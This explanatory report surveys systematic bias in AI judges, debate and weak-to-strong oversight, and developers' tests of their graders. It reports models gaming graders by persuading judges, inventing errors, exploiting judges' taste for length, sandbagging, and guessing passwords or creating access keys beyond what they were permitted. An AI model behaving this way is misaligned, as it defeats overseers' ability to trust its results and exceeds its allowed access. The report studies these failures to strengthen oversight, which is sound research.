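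| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, reasoning only | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

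The combined strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench but made Llama 13 points worse on LLMBar. Ties are probably one reason, because a judge's tie can be correct on MT-Bench, where people sometimes call ties too, but is always an error on LLMBar. Judging both orders, with no other change, also lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar.

The largest bias in the experiment was a preference for formatted text. Given the same content with and without formatting, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version. No strategy reduced length bias in every judge. The best strategy varied so much between the five judges,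 all from 2025 or earlier, that a developer with a newer judge would need to repeat the comparison.

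## Why is the problem harder when the model outperforms its overseer?

Separating an evaluator's bias from true quality requires a reliable reference judgment, and nobody has one for work that the overseer can't fully check. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on such work, often with help from other AI systems. Judging the same work repeatedly still reveals noise, but no analysis of the overseers' verdicts can reveal a bias that all the overseers share.

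*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear evaluation criteria and that people judge with systematic errors. The paper argues that AI alignment research includes many such tasks. Companies that hand this research to AI agents could therefore get convincing but wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

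### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Suppose overseer $j$ gives a response the score

$$g_j = f + e_j$$

where $f$ is the response's true quality and $e_j$ is the overseer's error. Now suppose instead that the true quality is lower by $h$ and every overseer's error is higher by $h$. The scores are then

$$(f-h)+(e_j+h) = f+e_j$$

which is exactly what they were before. No average, correlation or measure of disagreement can distinguish the two cases, because all of them use only the scores. If three overseers give a response 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three overseers may be 3 points too generous.

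*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that supervisors' labels alone may not determine how much weight a model should give each supervisor. It constructs two cases in which the correct labels differ but a pair of supervisors gives the same labels in both. A model learning from both supervisors should weight the first by 5/8 and the second by 3/8 in one case, and do the reverse in the other. Without any correct labels, every method of choosing the weights does badly in at least one case, however many unlabelled examples it has. But a few correct labels may be enough, because choosing weights for $m$ supervisors in the paper's setting leaves at most $m-1$ unknown numbers to estimate.

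The judges on Kohli's panel shared many errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three models matched another judge's wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where that judge was confidently wrong.

### Deference and confirmation bias

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, which seemed to show that a simple conversation could help people supervise a more knowledgeable model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had taken fewer turns (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and that accuracy was highest when people had asked the model nothing. Many participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer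 and deferred to the model when they didn't, which would be a less encouraging explanation of the 2022 result.

This strategy can look like good oversight. If a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model is right on 75% of the rest, the pair scores

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.85$$

The person catches mistakes only on the 40% of questions they could already answer, so they add nothing once the model gets those right too. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions might also lead to longer conversations. On a second task, about stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of turns was unrelated to accuracy.

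Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the first, with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could question it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research guidance GPT-4 had written for checking the answer. Accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done about as well by always accepting its answer.

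Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have become less confident in the wrong answers. Random misreadings would have raised confidence on some questions and lowered it on others, so the consistent rise looks like a bias. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and had taken this as support for its answer.

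GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the guidance for those was weak. Experts thought just 39% of its suggested lines of research would help a non-expert find the right answer. The experiment also used an older model and did not test full debates.

### What a strong model learns from a weak supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Researchers use it to simulate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The student can outperform its supervisor because some of the supervisor's errors are hard to learn. If a supervisor mislabels a random 20% of examples, the right label is still the best prediction for each type of example. If it instead marks every long answer as correct, the student will match the labels better by learning that rule.

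Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Most of their experiments used the errors that small language models naturally make, but an appendix compared errors that the student could reproduce exactly, purely random errors, and a mixture of the two. The structure of the errors, as well as the labels' overall accuracy, had a large effect on what the student learned.

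For a student that fits a linear model to unlimited labels, Li and Cai give an exact formula. Let $Pe$ be the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and $Qe$ the part that it can't. The mean squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor} = \lVert Pe\rVert^2+\lVert Qe\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student} = A+\lVert Pe\rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would still make if all its labels were correct. The student beats its supervisor when $\lVert Qe\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$. Errors without a pattern fall mostly in $Qe$, which the student filters out, while it inherits all of $Pe$. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Measuring the supervisors' accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

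The formula suggests that a more capable student could inherit more of its supervisor's errors, because it can represent more patterns. But Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that their strongest students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. The correct pattern may be easier for a strong language model to learn than the supervisor's mistaken one, even if the model could represent both.

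*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors with a specific systematic error. For example, a supervisor might recognise cows partly by the pasture behind them and so mislabel the few cows photographed in a desert. In the paper's theoretical model, with enough labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor if unusual examples are equally common in both of their training sets. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory.

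One remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. This worked across ten pairs of supervisor and student, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the unusual examples. However, it probably wouldn't remove an inherited error that the student had become confident about.

### How debate proposals treat judge error

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that false claims are easier to attack than to defend, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

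*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training, so the case depends on limiting systematic errors. Because people can't judge every debate, a model would usually judge in their place. The developer would therefore have to limit both the people's systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating them. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case and don't think current techniques could support it.

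The sketch relies on a form of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with ever smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. In the last round, if $v$ is the person's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability, the prover earns $v-\hat p$ for saying "too low" and $\hat p-v$ for saying "too high". The estimator loses the same amount.

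This design addresses arguments that contain a flaw nobody can locate. Suppose a false argument rests on ten claims, and both sides know that exactly one is wrong but not which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", its expected reward is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator doesn't have to find it.

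The calculation assumes the person's verdicts are right. If the person misjudges a random 10% of claims, true claims still pass 90% of the time and false ones only 10%, so honesty still scores better on average. But suppose the person accepts every claim written in technical language, true or false. An estimator that gives a false technical claim a 10% chance then loses 0.9 points when the prover says "too low". Training would teach the estimator to predict the person's mistakes and the prover to build its arguments from such claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

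Some arguments also tolerate occasional mistakes better than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being changed from its correct answer. (They corrected this definition in July 2026 after finding an error in their main theorem.) In their example, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. This argument has a $\rho$ of 4, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being misjudged, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time. A proof with 100 essential steps has a $\rho$ of 100. With the same 1% error rate and independent mistakes, at least one step would go wrong 63% of the time.

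Prover-estimator debate guarantees that an honest prover can win, but only if the prover has a stable argument. Without one, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, which makes it less useful but not less safe. But stability doesn't protect against a prover that can steer the debate. If the prover chooses only claims that the judge gets wrong, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial defence. The debater trying to refute a claim may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions. Its opponent can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever small fraction of answers is wrong, so nobody needs to know in advance where the judge errs.

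Irving points out that the protection depends on which questions the fraction covers. A person may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters might ask mostly questions from that 1%. Conversely, a commenter on the proposal noted that the questions relevant to any one debate are a tiny fraction of all questions, so the debater might be able to overwrite every answer that matters and defeat a true claim.

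### Debate experiments with weak judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias, such as needless jargon, extra length or flawed logic. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right, as in the two-by-two test for sycophancy.

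Among 369 participants, the four rhetorical techniques together moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Their estimated effects were similar, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six LLM judges, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller.

Debate can also correct a bias that judges already have. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, some people instead heard a single AI adviser argue for an assigned answer.

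| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The people in the first row began below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that mistaken beliefs had misled them. Debate seems to have corrected much of this, although 58% is still not far above chance. Results for AI judges were mixed, and Claude's decline could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a judge that was alone in its answer changed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

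The debaters in these experiments had not trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and the average of eight verdicts as the reward. Without debate, the model learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%.

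In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the small gain of 2 points, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

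The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. Limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic often invented errors and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's accuracy, although the replies relied heavily on emphatic, accusatory language. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them.

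Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which solutions also became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, which may explain part of the difference.

### Partial substitutes for a reference judgment

Researchers can hide the answers to checkable problems during training and use them only to measure the evaluator's errors. Kenton and colleagues did this to detect the fall in accuracy. The measurements may not carry over to tasks without answers, where a persuasive argument is harder to tell from a sound one. An answer key can also miss problems with the method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in AI solutions to science problems, gives the example of a solution that finds a number by flawless trial and error when the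 problem was meant to test analysis. LLM judges can look for such shortcuts but miss them on problems they couldn't solve themselves. An error rate measured on easier problems would therefore be too low for harder ones.

Another option is to plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches. This tests only errors that someone has thought of, which may differ from those that remain after training. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of arithmetic slips and subtle reasoning flaws, and the overseer catches 99% of the slips but 20% of the flaws. About 99% of the errors it misses are then reasoning flaws, yet it would score about 99% on a test that planted only slips. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that optimisation will concentrate an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

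Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this test by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. But the early mistakes were often obvious, and the solver sometimes mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong. They call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct.

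An overseer can run consistency checks without knowing the correct answers. Besides rewording a question or swapping two responses, the overseer can look for claims that contradict each other. Prover-estimator debate includes such a check in every round by rewarding the prover for predicting how the estimator's probabilities will conflict. These checks won't detect a bias that affects every version of a question equally. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a debater could change the sense of a term between parts of an argument. For example, "safe" might mean "passed its tests" in one claim and "unable to cause harm" in another. A judge who sees only one claim would have no reason to object. Prover-estimator debate doesn't catch this, but other protocols that cross-examine the debaters could.

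Developers can also get better judgments on a sample of questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time. Irving suggested this as one way to roughly estimate the judge's error rate without correct answers. The sample would have to come from the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, and the method still wouldn't detect any bias that the experts shared with the judge.

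## What do AI developers and public institutes test for?

OpenAI has measured how often an LLM judge agrees with human experts. Anthropic has measured whether its models grade work more leniently when it appears to be Claude's. Both tests cover judges that grade finished models, not the reward models used to train them.

### How well OpenAI's grader matches experts

*GDPval* (2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, such as preparing a revenue forecast. An expert compares a model's work with a human professional's and picks the better one or calls a tie. The first time experts graded a task, it took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. OpenAI therefore also built an automated grader on GPT-5, though OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

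A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is an expert's verdict and $A$ is the automated grader's, their agreement on one comparison is

$$1-|H-A|$$

The average was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts.

A grader can agree with experts more often than the 70.8% of the time that two experts agree with each other. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a correct verdict, and errors are independent and equally likely on every task. Two experts who were each right about 82% of the time would then agree 70.8% of the time, and a perfect grader would agree with each of them about 82% of the time. A grader that agreed with them 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time, so the 5-point gap in agreement would correspond to an 8-point gap in accuracy.

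Agreement also doesn't show which way the errors go. The average of $A-H$ would show whether the grader favours the models, but the appendix describing the grader doesn't report that average.

This makes one of the appendix's findings hard to interpret. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and OpenAI links this gap to research on self-preference. Experts also agree less with each other about capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, because the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on other companies' models. But without the direction of the errors, readers can't tell whether the grader favored OpenAI's models or was too harsh on them.

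As in Jain and colleagues' study, a grader can easily reach high agreement. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work in 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with them up to 87.5% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39.0% of comparisons, the same grader would agree with them at most 61% of the time.

OpenAI ran the grader over the dataset three times and calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the grades for each piece of work. These intervals cover noise in the grading but not the choice of tasks. The appendix doesn't report how often the three runs agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement with experts is noise.

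Some of the grader's errors are clearly systematic. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't reliably handle them, for instance when they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. The grader also lacks some fonts, so some files made by human professionals look different than they would on a normal computer. If they look worse, the models' win rates will be too high on every run. In one experiment, OpenAI's prompt told the model to use only fonts available on all platforms, which would protect the model's files from this problem but not the files made by professionals.

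In that experiment, a GPT-5 grader also picked the best of four submissions. If the automated grader then scored the winners, any bias the two graders shared would look like an improvement in quality, as in the best-of-16 example.

The experts' verdicts aren't a perfect reference either. When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work to be better in about 23% of their ratings.

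### Changing only the author's name

Anthropic often uses Claude models to grade other Claude models, so a judge that favoured its own family could hide bad behaviour. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety testing, describes a test for this. A small Claude model generated transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. The judge was told that either Claude or another company's model had produced the transcript, and then scored how safely the agent had behaved.

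As in Chae and colleagues' labelling experiment, only the label changes, so the design separates bias from noise well.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 and not statistically significant.

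Anthropic reported a similar test in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. This time, all the transcripts contained unacceptable behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of 0.1 points.

The two Mythos results may differ more in precision than in size. If the difference between the two scores for a transcript has a standard deviation of 1 point, estimating the average difference with a 95% margin of error of 0.1 points takes about 400 transcripts, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,500. A "clear" bias of 0.1 is consistent with an earlier estimate slightly below 0.1 whose confidence interval included zero.

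A judge can also have a small average bias but make large individual errors. A judge that was 5 points too lenient on 2% of transcripts and unbiased on the rest would have an average bias of 0.1 points. If those transcripts contained the worst behaviour, the judge would be a poor monitor. Publishing the distribution of the differences would let readers check for such errors.

The test also measures only the effect of being told who the author is. In the Mythos Preview version, Anthropic used transcripts from a model that wasn't among the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work. That version therefore can't detect a judge that overlooks a mistake because it would have made the same one. It also doesn't test for the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found, which depends on where an action appears rather than on a label.

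### Running an audit with different judges

In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model puts the tested model through simulated situations, and a judge model scores the result on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic had previously used an earlier model as the investigator to reduce the risk of a model favouring its own work. But Mythos Preview was much better at drawing out bad behaviour, so the company ran the audit twice, once with Claude Opus 4.6 as both investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles.

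Anthropic saw no sign of self-preference, because no metric showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an older model in one run and significantly better in the other. This is a lenient standard, since a biased judge could greatly exaggerate a model's lead without changing which model ranked higher.

Changing the investigator and the judge together also makes their effects impossible to separate. Suppose Mythos Preview is unusually good at provoking its own misbehaviour, which worsens its scores by 1 point relative to the other models', but grades itself 1 point too leniently. The effects would cancel, and the bias would go unnoticed. Having both judges score the same transcripts would avoid this problem, but wouldn't reveal a preference shared by two Claude models.

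Anthropic used Petri 2.0, an open-source version of the audit with fewer scenarios, for comparisons with other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored every transcript, and the card shows their average score over 362 investigations per model.

Averaging the three judges' scores reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If each judge were 0.6 points too lenient with its own company's models, the average would favour models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by 0.2 points each. Comparisons between those three companies' models would be fair, but a model from a fourth company would be at a disadvantage. Readers could estimate each judge's strictness and self-preference with a regression if they had the judges' separate scores, but the card's chart gives only the averages.

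By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had expanded the audit to about 4,100 investigations per model. The audit used two investigators, Mythos 5 and a version trained only to be helpful, but Mythos 5 was the only judge. Anthropic ran all the models it compared through the same audit, which avoids the false changes that Sunkavalli found when a new version of a judge graded essays.

The judge, Mythos 5, was also one of the models compared. On overall misaligned behaviour, it scored Mythos 5.1 better than itself but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Self-preference can't explain the improvement from Mythos 5 to 5.1, because it would have made the improvement look smaller. Favouritism towards its direct successor could have inflated the improvement, but it would also have helped Mythos 5.1 against Opus 5.

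Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots of this audit, including unrealistic scenarios and too few tests in languages other than English. All seven concern the situations the audit covers, not errors by the judge.

Tests that change the authorship label or the judge can also miss a preference for familiar reasoning. Changing the label can't rule this out, because the judge could favour the reasoning whoever is named as its author. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 1,000 transcripts per model for how well the model followed Claude's constitution, which sets out Claude's intended values. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might score well because it reasons like its grader, but didn't think this had much effect, citing an earlier test of self-preference in Claude graders.

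### Checking the judge's alarms by hand

People sometimes check an AI evaluator's individual verdicts. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts or excerpts that scored above a set threshold. Only one showed genuine behaviour related to sandbagging, and in that case the model seemed to be trying to hide that it had cheated rather than to look less capable.

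The threshold was deliberately low, so many false alarms were to be expected. At least one came from a systematic error. The company had split very long transcripts into parts, and the judge mistook one part for an incomplete submission. Running the judge again on the same part could easily produce the same mistake.

Reading only the flagged transcripts gives no estimate of how many cases the judge missed. If the researcher had also read a random 100 of the 980 unflagged transcripts and found no missed cases, the 95% upper limit would still be about 3% of the 980, or 29 missed cases.

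### How the checks compare

The table lists the checks mentioned in the published description of each test. A dash means that the description mentions none.

| Test | Repeated scoring | Order swapped | Author label changed | Compared with people | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* grader | Three runs | – | – | 65.7% agreement | 95% intervals |
| Claude authorship tests | – | Not applicable | Yes | – | 95% intervals |
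| Mythos Preview audit | Two judges, different transcripts | Not applicable | – | – | 95% intervals |
| Petri 2.0 comparison | Three judges, same transcripts | Not applicable | – | – | 95% intervals |
| Mythos 5.1 audit | One judge | Not applicable | – | – | 95% intervals |
| Sandbagging review | One judge | Not applicable | – | 20 flagged cases | – |

Five of the six tests come with confidence intervals, but only OpenAI's has a rate of agreement with experts. None of the descriptions includes how often a judge changed its score when it graded the same work again, so readers can't calculate an intraclass correlation for any of these judges. Order swaps matter only for the *GDPval* grader, because the others score one transcript at a time.

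The UK AI Security Institute's regression framework could fill several of these gaps, but its published examples use only simulated scores. Google DeepMind's debate experiments and Meta's sycophancy experiments also don't validate the judges used to assess a released model.

### What Anthropic found in its training rewards

Anthropic reported that, while training Mythos 5.1, it noticed that some computer-use tasks mistakenly rewarded destructive actions. A few showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which encouraged it to guess common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys.

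The habit spread to tasks outside training. In a new test with login screens, every Claude model guessed passwords in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of them. This error can be exploited on many tasks, and Li and colleagues found that errors of this type were the most likely to persist in their small multiplication experiment.

An audit then found that around half of the computer-use tasks either encouraged cheating or left an accessible way to cheat. Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them. Its earlier checks had missed these flaws partly because they used older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the tricks. Anthropic also hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its methods.

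Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how often cheating earned a reward. On a large group of programming tasks, this happened in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on a set of tasks that several models shared. The same judge assessed every model, so being equally strict with all of them wouldn't change which one appeared to cheat most. But the absolute rates depend on the judge's errors, which Anthropic does not estimate alongside the results. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.03% of honest episodes, about half of the 0.06% would be false alarms.

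Anthropic also measured grader awareness, meaning that a model mentions a grader in its reasoning when the prompt hasn't. Longer episodes contained more of it, and episode length changed during training, so the company analysed long and short episodes separately. Most long programming episodes showed grader awareness from the start of this training, and the rate didn't rise much afterwards. In tasks that train the model's values and general conduct, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

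A model can think about a grader without exploiting it. The steady rate suggests that this stage of training didn't make thinking about graders much more common, but it doesn't show whether the model got better at predicting what graders reward. The measure also counts only what the model writes down. In one simulated conversation about emotional support, neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned a grader, yet a tool that translates internal activations into words described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". That result came from an early version of Mythos 5.1, and the tool's descriptions may be wrong.

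Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company's card for the next version, released in November 2026, has sections on grader awareness and on bias in the model's own favour.

None of the tests described here measures the reward models that score open-ended answers during training. The audit of computer-use tasks can't show whether such a model gives higher scores to longer answers or to answers that agree with a mistaken user. OpenAI didn't publish the size of any such bias after the GPT-4o rollback. A developer could measure these biases by applying the rewriting and sycophancy tests to its own reward models.
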